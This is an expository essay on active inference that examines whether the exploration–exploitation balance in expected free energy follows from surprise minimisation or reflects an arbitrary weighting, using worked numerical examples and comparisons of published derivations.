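# Exploration and exploitation in active inference: derived from surprise minimisation or set by a separate scalar

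## Surprise, free energy and the two terms that must be balanced

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Researchers use it to model human and animal behaviour, and engineers use it to build artificial agents. On this theory, an agent perceives and acts so as to keep surprise low, where surprise is the improbability of an observation under the agent's own model of the world. The agent chooses between courses of action by scoring each one with a single quantity, the expected free energy. A course of action scores better the more likely it is to lead to outcomes the agent wants, and the more likely it is to teach the agent something. These do not always go together, so the question is whether the theory fixes how much an agent will give up in order to learn, or whether somebody chooses the amount.

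Anyone who must act before knowing everything faces the exploration–exploitation dilemma. To exploit is to take the option that looks best on present knowledge, and to explore is to try something mainly to gain knowledge, which may or may not prove useful later. A bird exploits when it flies straight to the patch where it last found prey, and explores when it gives up some feeding time to look around from a vantage point first. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, designers have often added a separate mechanism for exploration. For example, the agent picks a random action some fraction of the time or receives a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and the designer sets the fraction or the size of the bonus.

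Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, report that advocates of active inference see an advantage in their agents needing no such addition, but go on to dispute the point. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, write that the expected free energy specifies "the optimal balance" between seeking goals and seeking novelty, given the agent's preferences. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the expected free energy consists of.

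### Surprise and its upper bound

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, the agent's own actions and the observations it receives. A state is hidden if the agent has no direct access to it. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the warmth on an agent's sensors is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. The model must contain the probability of each starting state, of moving from one state to another under each action, and of each observation given each state. With actions left implicit, the model can be written as p(o, s), where o stands for observations and s for states.

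The surprise of an observation is its negative log probability under this model, −ln p(o), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Either outcome of a fair coin flip has a surprise of 0.693 nats, and an event to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Surprise in this technical sense does not require the agent to feel anything. "Belief" is also a technical term here, meaning a probability distribution over some variable.

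The usual reason given for why an agent should keep surprise low is survival. A living thing has to keep its sensations within a hospitable range, and if its model gives high probability to observations inside that range, a surprising observation is a sign of trouble. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) argues more abstractly, from what a thing must do if it exists. A thing that persists keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, which therefore have high probability and low surprise.

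Surprise is hard to compute, however. To find p(o) the agent would have to add up p(o, s) over every combination of hidden states that could have produced the observation, and for any model of realistic size there are far too many. Active inference borrows a standard way round this from statistics. The agent keeps an approximate belief q(s) about the hidden states and measures how far it lies from the correct belief p(s|o), which Bayes' rule would give. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With E for the average over q,

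KL( q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ) = E( ln q(s) − ln p(s|o) )

= E( ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ) + ln p(o).

The average in the second line is the variational free energy, F. It contains only things the agent has to hand, its belief and its model. Since the divergence cannot be negative, F + ln p(o) cannot be negative either, and therefore

F ≥ −ln p(o).

So F is an upper bound on surprise, and the bound is exact when the agent's belief is the correct one. If one splits p(o, s) into p(o|s) times p(s), the same quantity falls into two parts:

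F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − E( ln p(o|s) ).

The divergence is called complexity, and it measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior beliefs. The average of ln p(o|s) is called accuracy, and it is high when the states the agent now believes in make the observation likely. To keep F low, the agent must therefore find an explanation that fits the data while departing as little as possible from its prior beliefs.

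Suppose a tank is equally likely to be full or empty, and a knock on its side sounds dull nine times in ten if it is full and one time in ten if it is empty. The agent hears a dull sound, which its model gave a probability of one half, so the surprise is 0.693 nats. If the agent kept its belief at 50 per cent for full, complexity would be zero and accuracy would be −1.204, giving an F of 1.204. If it became certain that the tank was full, accuracy would improve to −0.105, but complexity would rise to 0.693, giving an F of 0.799. The correct belief, 90 per cent for full, has a complexity of 0.368 and an accuracy of −0.325, so F falls to 0.693, which equals the surprise. Perception in active inference is this kind of adjustment. A change of belief adds to F through the complexity term, but it counts with the opposite sign when the agent plans.

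### Preferences and the expected free energy

Perception can lower F only to the level of surprise. To lower surprise itself, the agent has to act to change its observations. The theory represents what the agent wants as a preference distribution, written p̃(o) here, which gives high probability to outcomes the agent wants and low probability to those it does not. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as optimism built into the model: humans have a built-in expectation of a body temperature around 37°C, and act to make it true.

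In practice, the modeller writes down the preference distribution. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2019) simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze and assigned 0 to the starting position, 2 to a small reward, 4 to a large reward and −2 to finding nothing. A softmax function turns these log preferences into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With these values, the rat "expects" a large reward about 55 times (e⁴) as strongly as it expects to remain at the start.

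The device makes the theory less clear, because the agent now has two distributions over the same future, one for what it forecasts and one for what it prefers. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) complain in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that writers in the field use one symbol for both the preferences and the probability of an observation under the generative model, and that this hides inconsistencies. The word "surprise" is ambiguous in the same way. A cold night that the agent foresees perfectly is unsurprising under its forecast but very surprising under a preference for warmth. In active inference, avoiding surprise through action means avoiding surprise under the preferences.

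A policy, written π, is a sequence of actions that the agent considers. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, based their account of choice on the premise that agents minimise the expected free energy of future outcomes, and the score of a policy is accordingly its expected free energy, G(π). Since the observations have not arrived yet, the agent averages over those it predicts:

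G(π) = E( ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

Here q(s|π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden states under the policy, and E averages over the states and outcomes it forecasts. The term p̃(o, s) is a version of the generative model biased towards preferred outcomes. One can build it by combining the preference p̃(o) with the belief q(s|o, π) that the agent would hold after seeing o. Put this in, gather the two beliefs about states together, and G separates:

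G(π) = − E( ln p̃(o) ) − E( KL( q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π) ) ).

The average of ln p̃(o) is the policy's pragmatic value, also called extrinsic value, and has the same role as expected reward in other frameworks. The averaged divergence is the information gain, or epistemic value, which measures in nats how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. Both terms enter G with a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks high pragmatic value and high information gain.

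There is another common way to read the same quantity. Information gain is equal to the uncertainty of the forecast outcomes, minus the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. With that substitution,

G(π) = KL( q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o) ) + E( H( p(o|s) ) ),

where H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. The divergence is the risk: how far the outcomes that the agent forecasts differ from those it prefers. The remaining term is the ambiguity, which is large when even a known state leaves the observation uncertain. An agent lowers ambiguity by going where observations are clear, and Da Costa and colleagues offer the example of switching on a light in a dark room. They also point out the kinship with F, in which complexity takes the place of risk, and accuracy that of ambiguity.

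These are two arrangements of one formula, so the agent balances two terms rather than four. Champion and colleagues count four formulations of G in the literature, and note that the field has not settled which is the definition from which the others follow. Da Costa and colleagues, for instance, begin with preferences over hidden states. Risk over states exceeds risk over outcomes by a further divergence, and the two versions agree only when that divergence is small. Everything below uses preferences over outcomes, for which the two arrangements above agree exactly.

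Behaviour also depends on the policy precision, γ. In the standard scheme, the agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−γG(π)), so it nearly always picks the policy with the lowest G when γ is high and picks almost at random when γ is low. A low γ produces undirected exploration, in which the agent is about as likely to try an option it knows to be worthless as one it knows nothing about. Because γ multiplies the whole of G, it changes how reliably the agent picks the best-scoring policy but not how G weighs pragmatic value against information gain.

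### Learning where one is and learning how things work

An agent may be unsure of its model's parameters, such as how often a given state produces a given observation, as well as of hidden states. G can also include the information gained about these parameters. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) gives the full expression with three terms: pragmatic value, information gain about states (called salience in the literature) and information gain about parameters (novelty). Its proposed method keeps only the novelty term. When the preference distribution is flat, all outcomes are equally preferred, so the pragmatic value is constant and only curiosity guides the agent.

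Schwartenbeck and colleagues use tea to explain the difference between hidden states and parameters. Whether a cup of tea contains milk is a question about a hidden state, while what milky tea tastes like is a question about a parameter. Someone who has never drunk milky tea can't learn its taste by looking into the cup.

In their simulations, the two sorts of curiosity behave differently. In one task the rat chose between an arm of the maze with a certain small reward and an arm with a large reward of unknown probability. When the true probability was one half, the rat took the uncertain arm repeatedly at first. After about ten trials it had become confident of that probability and switched to the safe arm, although the odds had not changed. When the parameter term was switched off and choices were made precise, an agent was very unlikely to discover an uncertain arm that gave a reward three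 times in four.

In another task, the uncertain arm gave a reward with a probability of either 75 or 25 per cent, depending on the context, and the rat could first visit a cue that revealed the context. Because the context changed at random from trial to trial, there was nothing lasting to learn about the arm, and the full agent visited the cue at the start of every trial. Without the term for information about states, the agent valued the cue no more than staying where it was, and it settled on the safe arm. An agent with only the state term did badly in the task without a cue. It always took the safe arm there, because it had no hidden state to discover and the uncertain arm looked merely ambiguous. These results show what the terms do in agents that have them, but they are not evidence that the terms follow from surprise minimisation.

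### A lever and a lamp

This report uses one small example from here on. An agent has a lever, a lamp and two boxes. The lever gives a reward with probability 0.8. The agent already knows this probability, and the lever has no connection with the boxes, so pulling it teaches the agent nothing. One box contains a reward, and the two boxes are equally likely to be the one. The lamp gives no reward, but it always shows correctly which box contains one. The boxes stay locked until the agent has read the lamp, so it cannot open one by guessing. At the first step, the agent chooses between pulling the lever and reading the lamp.

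Reward has a log preference of c, and the other three outcomes at this step (no reward, lamp shows left, lamp shows right) each have 0. The number c is the preference scale, which is the difference in log probability, in nats, between a wanted outcome and a neutral one under the preference distribution. Exponentiating the log preferences and dividing by Z = e^c + 3 gives probabilities, so the log probability of reward is c − ln Z and that of each other outcome is −ln Z.

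For the lever, the pragmatic value is 0.8(c − ln Z) + 0.2(−ln Z), which comes to 0.8c − ln Z. The information gain is zero. Hence

G(lever) = ln Z − 0.8c.

For the lamp, both possible outcomes are neutral, and the pragmatic value is −ln Z. Before the reading the agent gives each box a probability of one half, and after it one box has probability 1. The divergence between those two beliefs is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever box it turns out to be. Hence

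G(lamp) = ln Z − 0.693.

The ln Z appears in both scores and has no influence on the choice. What remains is a comparison of 0.8c with 0.693. Take c = 0.5, a mild preference on which the agent "expects" reward about 1.65 times as strongly as any other single outcome. Then ln Z is 1.537, and the scores in nats are these:

| | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
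| Lever | −1.137 | 0 | 0.636 | 0.500 | 1.137 |
| Lamp | −1.537 | 0.693 | 0.843 | 0 | 0.843 |

The lamp's G is lower by 0.293 nats, so the agent favours it. Both readings give the same totals but different reasons for the lamp's advantage. In one, the lamp is better because it provides information. In the other, it is better despite a higher risk because its signal is perfectly clear, whereas the lever would leave the agent unsure of the outcome even if it knew everything about the boxes. The agent would read the lamp 57 per cent of the time with a policy precision of 1 and about 91 per cent with a precision of 8.

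Each policy in the example is one step long, so the lamp's score does not include the reward in the box. Its 0.693 nats come only from the change in belief, and the score would be the same if the boxes never opened. Pulling the lever provides no information only because the agent already knows the lever's odds. If the agent had initially considered every payout rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, its first pull would have provided 0.193 nats of information about that rate and its second 0.137, with less from each further pull.

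### Where the term comes from, and what it weighs

The lamp wins at c = 0.5 because of the 0.693, and two things about that number need explaining. The first is why the score includes it at all. An agent that avoids surprise should seek preferred outcomes, since those are by definition the unsurprising ones. It is less clear why the same agent should seek to change its mind, when F includes a penalty for doing so.

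The other question is why the information gain counts at full weight, with one nat of information equal to one nat of preference. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) multiplies the information gain by an explicit curiosity coefficient, β, and describes it as the exchange rate between information and pragmatic cost. The standard G has no such coefficient, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. But the preferences can also introduce a weight, since a large enough c would make the agent choose the lever. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe an "implicit weighting" that depends on how precise the agent's preferences are and how uncertain it is about the world.

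Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Proving that the information term belongs in G would not determine c, and someone who thinks the term was added without being derived could still consistently hold that it has a correct weight.

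## The case that the balance follows from minimising surprise

The best-known objection to the idea that agents minimise surprise is the dark-room problem. Nothing unexpected happens in an empty, silent, unlit room, so an agent that only minimised surprise should find such a room and stay there until it starved. Animals do not do this, and an agent that did would never explore.

One reply to the dark-room objection is that the agent acts to reduce surprise under its preferences rather than under its forecast. If its preference distribution gives high probability to food and warmth, an hour of hunger in the dark is very surprising under that distribution, even if the agent predicted it accurately. This explains why the agent would leave the room to get what it wants, but not why it would look around before deciding where to go.

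In another reply, Friston and colleagues (2022) use a dark room as their example of high ambiguity because it offers "no precise information at hand". They infer that the agents they describe are unlikely to enter one, and add that risk limits how far an agent will go to reduce ambiguity.

Both replies can be checked on the agent with the lever and the lamp. Suppose it may also do nothing, which always leads to the outcome "no reward". At c = 0.5, doing nothing has a G of ln Z, or 1.537, against 1.137 for the lever and 0.843 for the lamp. The agent prefers the lever to doing nothing by 0.4 nats because the lever may give a reward, and the lamp by 0.693 nats because the lamp is informative. Doing nothing has zero ambiguity because its outcome is always the same, so its whole score is risk. A dark room is ambiguous only if the modeller has the agent receive random signals there rather than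 none. The result also depends on the preferences. An agent that gave "no reward" a log preference more than 0.693 nats above the lamp's two outcomes would do nothing.

### What an agent must believe about itself

The lamp wins this comparison because G includes information gain, and that inclusion still needs an argument. Friston and his co-authors offered one in 2015, based on what an agent must believe about its own behaviour:

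1. An agent that goes on existing keeps its average surprise within bounds over the long run. It does so by minimising variational free energy.
2. An agent acts on its beliefs about which policy it is pursuing. It can choose observations that lower its free energy, but only if it believes that this is how it behaves.
3. Its beliefs about its own policies must therefore agree with the first premise. It must consider a policy more probable the less free energy it expects from that policy.
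4. The observations that would settle a policy's free energy lie in the future, so the agent can only average over the observations it forecasts.
5. Hence the prior probability of a policy falls as its expected free energy G rises, and G contains information gain.

The argument for the third premise is a reductio. A system whose long-run averages settle down can exist only if the entropy of its states has an upper bound, and entropy is average surprise. So a system that did not believe it would keep its average surprise down would, in effect, not believe it would exist.

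If the argument works, an agent with consistent beliefs about itself is already curious, so nobody has to add curiosity. But the reductio doesn't fully support the third premise, because survival only requires average surprise to stay below some limit, and many policies may do that without coming near the minimum. The fourth premise also doesn't specify how to take the average. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley extend variational free energy to future observations in another way and get a different quantity, the free energy of the future.

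### Curiosity that fades by itself

The 2015 paper claims that this resolves the exploration–exploitation dilemma, because information gain guides the agent until there is nothing left to learn, and then pragmatic value takes over. An agent that minimises G needs no schedule for reducing exploration, whereas a designer in reinforcement learning who has the agent act at random some fraction of the time usually has to decide how that fraction should shrink.

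Once the agent has read the lamp, it would learn nothing from a second reading, so the lamp's score rises from 0.843 to 1.537. Opening the box that the lamp indicated is certain to bring a reward and scores ln Z − c, or 1.037. The lever still scores 1.137. The agent therefore opens the box, which has the lowest score, without a separate instruction to stop exploring.

Information about parameters runs out more slowly. The information gain from the lever of unknown payout described earlier falls from 0.193 nats on the first pull to about 0.005 after a hundred. Curiosity does not fade when the world keeps changing, so the rat simulated by Schwartenbeck and colleagues was right to keep visiting the cue.

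Information gain fades as the agent learns, which is an advantage over random exploration, but the fading doesn't show how much weight information gain should have. If it were doubled or halved, it would still reach zero when there was nothing left to learn. The agent would just explore for longer or for less time before then.

### The route from physics

Friston and several co-authors have also tried to derive expected free energy (G) from physics, without premises about what an agent believes. According to *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), a particle (anything with a boundary, including a person) that actively minimises G will organise itself, and its behaviour will on average appear to minimise risk and ambiguity. The founders' position also requires the converse, that whatever persists in the right way minimises G.

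The 2022 account by Friston and colleagues aims at the converse. It assumes the following:

1. *Noisy motion.* Every state of the world changes through a regular flow, which depends on the current states but not on the date, plus random fluctuations. The fluctuations are fast and normally distributed, their size does not depend on the state, and those acting on different parts of the system are independent.
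2. *A steady state.* The system keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, so the probability of finding it in each state stops changing. Part of the flow then runs towards less surprising states, while the rest circulates among equally surprising ones.
3. *A boundary.* External states affect the particle's internal states only through its sensory states, and internal states affect the outside only through its active states. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket.
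4. *Internal states as beliefs.* For each sensory state there is a most likely internal state, and the theory defines this as encoding a probability distribution over external states. The particle must have more internal states than sensory ones, and more active ones too.
5. *No noise of its own.* The random fluctuations on the particle's sensory, active and internal states shrink to nothing, while the environment goes on fluctuating. Friston and colleagues call such a particle "precise" and argue that large things qualify because their noise averages out.

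The first four assumptions yield a particle whose most likely internal and active states change in ways that reduce variational free energy. It responds to what it senses from moment to moment. Friston and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated arm that produces handwriting, but acknowledge that the particle still lacks the ability to plan.

To get planning, they turn from single states to whole paths through time. (For paths, the boundary alone makes inside and outside independent given the blanket, without the steady state.) Let s be the course of external events, o the course of the particle's sensations, and a the course of its own internal and active states. Bayes' rule gives

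−ln P(a) = E( ln P(s|a) − ln P(s) − ln P(a|s) ),

where E averages over the external events that are likely given a. The left side is the improbability of the particle's behaviour, which physicists call its action. The right side does not mention observations. Its last term measures how uncertain the particle's behaviour remains once the external events are known.

This is where the fifth assumption comes in. Without noise of its own, the particle's behaviour is exactly as uncertain, given external events, as its sensations are. So one may replace −ln P(a|s) with −ln P(o|s), whose average is the ambiguity:

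−ln P(a) = E( ln P(s|a) − ln P(s) − ln P(o|s) ).

The right side is now an expected free energy, with P(s) serving as preferences over external events. The information term therefore enters through the assumption that the agent's own random fluctuations vanish. Friston and colleagues stress that G in this derivation is the improbability of the behaviour itself, not a bound on anything, so the course with the lowest G is the most likely. The proof has a small gap. The replacement is valid on average over all the particle's possible paths, but it holds for each path separately only if exp(−G) sums to one over the paths, which the derivation does not show.

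Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, reach the same equation from fewer assumptions, without requiring a steady state or a Markov blanket. They assume that agent and environment evolve together as a random process, and that the agent is precise, meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of external events determines everything it observes and does. They also assume that the set of possible paths is countable, as it is when time is discrete and there are finitely many states, and leave continuous paths for future work. The precision assumption also closes the gap, because if s determines both o and a, each has probability 1 given s, so both logarithms are zero and one can replace the other for any path. They conclude that any behaviour meeting these conditions minimises risk and ambiguity, and so combines exploration with exploitation.

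That conclusion is weakened because the step that introduces the ambiguity term also sets it to zero. If external events determine what the agent observes, P(o|s) is 1 and there is no ambiguity to minimise. Only the risk term remains in the equation, so an action is less probable the more its futures differ from those the agent was likely to have anyway. The 2022 derivation has the same problem in the strict limit, because the starting state and external events determine the path of a particle without noise.

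A defender could answer that an agent's model is much coarser than the world, and that observations are ambiguous under a coarse model. Da Costa and colleagues warn against confusing external states with the agent's representations of them, and they leave representations out of the paper. But coarse states do not determine what the agent observes and does, so the replacement is no longer exact. Neither derivation addresses how far off it would be for a real animal or robot.

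Another difficulty is that the theory treats a forecast as the agent's preferences. In both derivations, P(s) is simply the probability of external events given the agent's past, averaged over whatever the agent might do. For an agent that always pulls the lever and never looks at the lamp, futures with lever-pulling are probable and therefore count as preferred, so it satisfies the equation as well as a curious agent would. Da Costa and colleagues present this generality as a strength, since any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. But it also means that the equation is compatible with any amount of curiosity. The physics permits an engineer to write down a preference distribution in advance and then minimise G, but does not require it.

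### How the founders justify the score now

Recent work by the founders relies on this derivation. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (December 2025), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues introduce G as part of the agent's prior beliefs. Before it observes anything further, the agent considers a course of action more probable the lower its G. For the form of G, they refer to the path-integral formulation, which is the derivation just described. They also point out that G combines two established ideas of optimal behaviour, one from Bayesian decision theory, about how to choose given one's costs, and one from the theory of optimal experimental design, about how to choose the most informative observation.

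In their scheme the agent forms beliefs about its own actions by minimising variational free energy, which returns the prior over actions unchanged. That prior already contains G. The preference for information is therefore in the model from the start, rather than generated by minimising free energy in the present, and the justification for including it has to come from the physics or from the 2015 consistency argument.

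The same paper adds a further kind of information gain. Besides learning about hidden states and parameters, the agent can now value observations that help it decide between rival models of how its world is structured. Friston and colleagues use this in a game with three coloured balls, where the agent must discover the rule that makes a choice correct. The new term is also measured in nats and has no coefficient. This is consistent with the theory, in which information about anything the agent is uncertain of has value, but it makes the amount of curiosity depend on which unknowns the modeller includes. An agent that considers several possible rules has more to be curious about than one that assumes a single rule, even if their preferences are identical.

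### What the simulations compared

The simulations in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* also provide evidence about whether the terms of G are useful. Besides the full agent and the "broken" agents that lacked one term, Schwartenbeck and colleagues built three agents to compete with each other. All three valued reward. One also sought information about parameters, and another also avoided ambiguity about hidden states. The third had neither drive, but explored at random because its policy precision was low, and learned from whatever it found. Each played 100 simulated experiments of 32 trials. The safe arm of the maze gave one food pellet, and the risky arm gave four with a probability of either 85 or 15 per cent.

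Without a cue, the agent that sought information about parameters soon learned which arm was better, and it collected the most reward when the risky arm usually gave one. The random agent reached the same estimates much more slowly, and the agent that avoided ambiguity never left the safe arm. When the risky arm seldom gave a reward, exploring it didn't help, because the safe arm was the right choice. When the agents could consult a cue and the context varied from trial to trial, the agent that avoided ambiguity clearly did best, because what the others learned in one trial was useless in the next. With a cue and a stable context, both directed explorers beat the random one.

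Noisy choices can partly make up for a missing parameter term. When Schwartenbeck and colleagues made the choices of the agent without this term very noisy, it developed a weak preference for the better arm, which it was otherwise very unlikely to discover. They suggest that random exploration may be useful to an animal that cannot assess its own uncertainty.

Directed exploration therefore helps when there is something useful to find out, and each kind of information gain helps in the tasks that call for it. The comparisons do not test how the terms should be weighted, because each term was either fully present or absent. The agents also did not always maximise food. When the risky arm gave a large reward on half of visits, it yielded an average of two pellets a visit and the safe arm yielded one, yet the full agent settled on the safe arm once it knew the odds. This choice was optimal under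 the log preferences the modellers had set, which were 4 for a large reward, 2 for a small one and −2 for nothing. The risky arm therefore had an average log preference of 1, compared with 2 for the safe arm.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues also draw a testable prediction from the form of G. If information and reward are simply added together, an informative option should gain the same value whether the reward at stake is large or small. Some animal experiments fit the idea that information has a value of its own. Pigeons prefer an option that gives two pellets on average, with a signal telling them in advance how many they will get, to one that always gives three. But Blanchard and others found in 2015 that monkeys wanted advance information more when more water was at stake, and the simulated agent showed no such effect. It reproduced the monkeys' behaviour only when policy precision rose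 with the value of the options, so the fit depends on a quantity outside G. Schwartenbeck and colleagues concede that their framework also fails to predict the experimental finding that information becomes more valuable when there is more time left to use it.

### One nat for one nat

The founders of active inference regard the relative weight of exploration and exploitation as settled. Da Costa and colleagues write that the objective "canonically weighs" the two, and *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes agents that dissolve the dilemma by optimally balancing risk, ambiguity and novelty.

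Da Costa and colleagues argue for this by comparison with tuning a reward function. In their maze, an agent makes two moves. One arm pays $1,000 per move spent there, the other costs $1,000 per move, and a cue elsewhere reveals which is which. An agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer any first move. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain will leave the starting point, but is as likely to try an arm as to read the cue. Their active inference agent, they write, reads the cue and then collects $1,000 with certainty. A designer could make the other agents equally careful by charging them $1 for standing still and counting the loss as $1,001. But $1,005 would work equally well, and in a more complex task the choice might change the behaviour in unexpected ways. They conclude that it is better to use the true reward and rely on G to make the agent cautious and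 curious.

The numbers in the example do not support the contrast. The log preferences are 1,000 for the good arm, −1,000 for the bad one and 0 elsewhere, so the expected preference is 0 both for trying an arm and for reading the cue. The agent is equally uncertain about the context whichever move it makes, and neither move is ambiguous, since the state determines what the agent will see. The two moves therefore have the same G, and the active inference agent has no more reason than its rival to play safe. The example also converts each dollar into one nat, so the cue's 0.693 nats of information are worth about 69 cents. If the same sums had been entered in cents, that information would be worth less than one cent.

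G fixes how much a nat of information gain counts relative to a nat of pragmatic value. Both terms come from a single logarithm, so both are in nats and have equal weight. In the physical derivation, G equals the improbability of the agent's behaviour, and multiplying the information gain by 2 would break that equality. The derivation also requires a policy precision of 1, although modellers routinely use other values.

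On this view, two agents with the same model of the world explore different amounts only if they want different things, or want them more or less strongly. When c is 0.5, the agent reads the lamp first. Once c exceeds 0.866, 0.8c is greater than 0.693 and the agent pulls the lever instead. The founders would say that the agent with the higher c values a nat of information exactly as much as the other, but wants the reward more.

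## The case that minimising surprise does not yield exploration

When the founders count a nat of information as much as a nat of preference, they assume that information gain belongs in the score, expected free energy (G). Their 2015 argument for including it left open how to average free energy over observations the agent can only forecast. Millidge and colleagues argue that G is not the natural extension of variational free energy to the future, and that the natural extension contains no reward for information.

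### A free energy of the future

Their argument starts from what variational free energy does in the present. They require any extension to have the same two properties:

1. *It is a divergence between the agent's belief about hidden states and its generative model.* Minimising it then brings the belief closer to the correct one.
2. *It is an upper bound on surprise.* An agent that minimised something other than an upper bound might fail to minimise surprise.

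To build such a quantity, they keep the terms of variational free energy and make three changes. The generative model becomes the biased model p̃(o, s). The belief becomes the one the agent would hold after seeing the outcome. The average now runs over the outcomes the agent forecasts under the policy, as well as over hidden states. The result is the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E( ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

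G differs from it in one place:

G(π) = E( ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

The first term of the free energy of the future is the belief held after observing the outcome, whereas the first term of G is the forecast made beforehand.

*Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, 2021) derives the free energy of the future differently. An agent that plans ahead must consider what it would believe after each possible outcome. The derivation therefore finds the belief that minimises variational free energy for each outcome, then averages these minima over the outcomes. This gives the same formula if one also assumes, as in G, that the biased model does not depend on which states the agent can reach from its present one.

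### Which side of surprise the bound is on

The proof that the free energy of the future satisfies the second requirement is short. For a single outcome, p̃(o) is the sum of p̃(o, s) over all hidden states. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(s|o, π), and the sum becomes the average, under that belief, of the ratio p̃(o, s) / q(s|o, π). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Hence −ln p̃(o) is at most the average of ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s) over hidden states. Averaging both sides over the forecast outcomes gives

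− E( ln p̃(o) ) ≤ FEF(π).

The left side is expected surprise, which is negative pragmatic value. The gap between the two sides is the approximation error, which measures how far, on average, the agent's belief after each outcome is from the belief p̃(s|o) that the biased model implies.

The relation to G takes one more line. Information gain is the average of ln q(s|o, π) − ln q(s|π). Subtract it from the free energy of the future, and the terms in q(s|o, π) cancel:

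FEF(π) − information gain = E( ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s) ) = G(π).

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in G by construction and does not come from variational inference. The identity alone doesn't prove this, since one could equally describe the free energy of the future as G with a penalty added. Their case depends on the second requirement, which G usually fails. Put the two results together and

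G(π) = expected surprise + approximation error − information gain.

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the approximation error is close to zero and G is lower than expected surprise by the amount of the information gain. G is then a lower bound on expected surprise, so lowering G need not lower expected surprise. To bring the two closer together, the agent would have to reduce its information gain, but minimising G favours actions that increase it.

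However, G is an upper bound on expected surprise when the approximation error is larger than the information gain. This could happen when an agent still infers badly but has little left to learn. Millidge and colleagues expect it to be rare, because inference reduces the error and an agent that minimises G looks for policies with high information gain.

They also examine attempts to derive G directly from expected surprise. One repeats the Jensen argument with the forecast q(s|π) in place of the later belief. This produces the right expression but averages it as if outcomes and hidden states were independent, so the result equals G only if outcomes carry no information about states. Another, from Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis, goes through the free energy of the future and assumes that the belief after an outcome equals the forecast before it. Under either assumption the information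 gain, which is the disputed term, is zero, so these proofs justify G only in that case.

One reply comes from the founders' later work, where the derivation from physics makes G the improbability of the agent's behaviour rather than a bound on surprise. It therefore doesn't matter whether G is above or below surprise. This answers the objection but gives up the simpler claim that averaging free energy over the future gives G.

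Another reply is that learning now lowers surprise later. As the agent learns, information gain falls towards zero and G approaches expected surprise, which may be lower than the agent would otherwise have reached. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but point out that reinforcement learning designers give the same reason for adding exploration bonuses by hand. They do not rule out that surprise minimisation could produce exploration. Their proof assumes that each time step is scored separately, and they suggest that an agent that modelled linked time steps, and its own learning, might explore in a Bayes-optimal way. They also leave open whether the original continuous-time version of the theory has a connection that the discrete version lacks.

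### Penalised or merely worthless

Millidge and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that their functional "actively discourages" exploration. To show this, they split the biased model into a likelihood p̃(o|s) and the forecast q(s|π), which gives

FEF(π) = − E( ln p̃(o|s) ) + information gain.

Information gain now has a plus sign in a quantity that the agent minimises. It has become the complexity term of variational free energy.

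But G normally uses a different split of the biased model, into the preference p̃(o) and the agent's own later belief q(s|o, π). With that split and exact inference, the two beliefs in the free energy of the future cancel:

FEF(π) = E( ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o) − ln q(s|o, π) ) = − E( ln p̃(o) ).

Only expected surprise remains, so information has zero value rather than negative value. The two formulas are compatible because, under this split, the likelihood term contains an equal amount of information gain with a minus sign. Information gain appears as a penalty only if the likelihood term is held fixed while the information gain changes. At c = 0.5 the lamp's free energy of the future is 1.537 nats and the lever's is 1.137, so the agent pulls the lever, as it would at any positive c.

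The penalty on information gain is more real if the likelihood in the biased model is simply the true one, p(o|s). The free energy of the future is then the entropy of the forecast outcomes and does not depend on preferences. In the tank example, where the sound of a knock is right nine times in ten, knocking would add 0.368 nats for the information gained and 0.325 for the uncertainty of the sound, a total of 0.693. If the sound were unrelated to the contents and dull half the time, the information term would be zero and the uncertainty of the sound would contribute the full 0.693. Not knocking would add nothing. This agent avoids unpredictable observations whether or not they are informative, as in the dark-room objection. It is therefore discouraged from exploring as a side effect of being discouraged from variety, and this depends on a split of the biased model that users of G do not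 normally make.

### Matching the desired future

Millidge and colleagues did not want to give up exploration, and proposed a replacement for G that they considered better grounded. An agent should act to reduce the difference between the future it predicts and the future it desires. They call this difference the free energy of the expected future:

FEEF(π) = KL( q(o, s|π) ‖ p̃(o, s) ).

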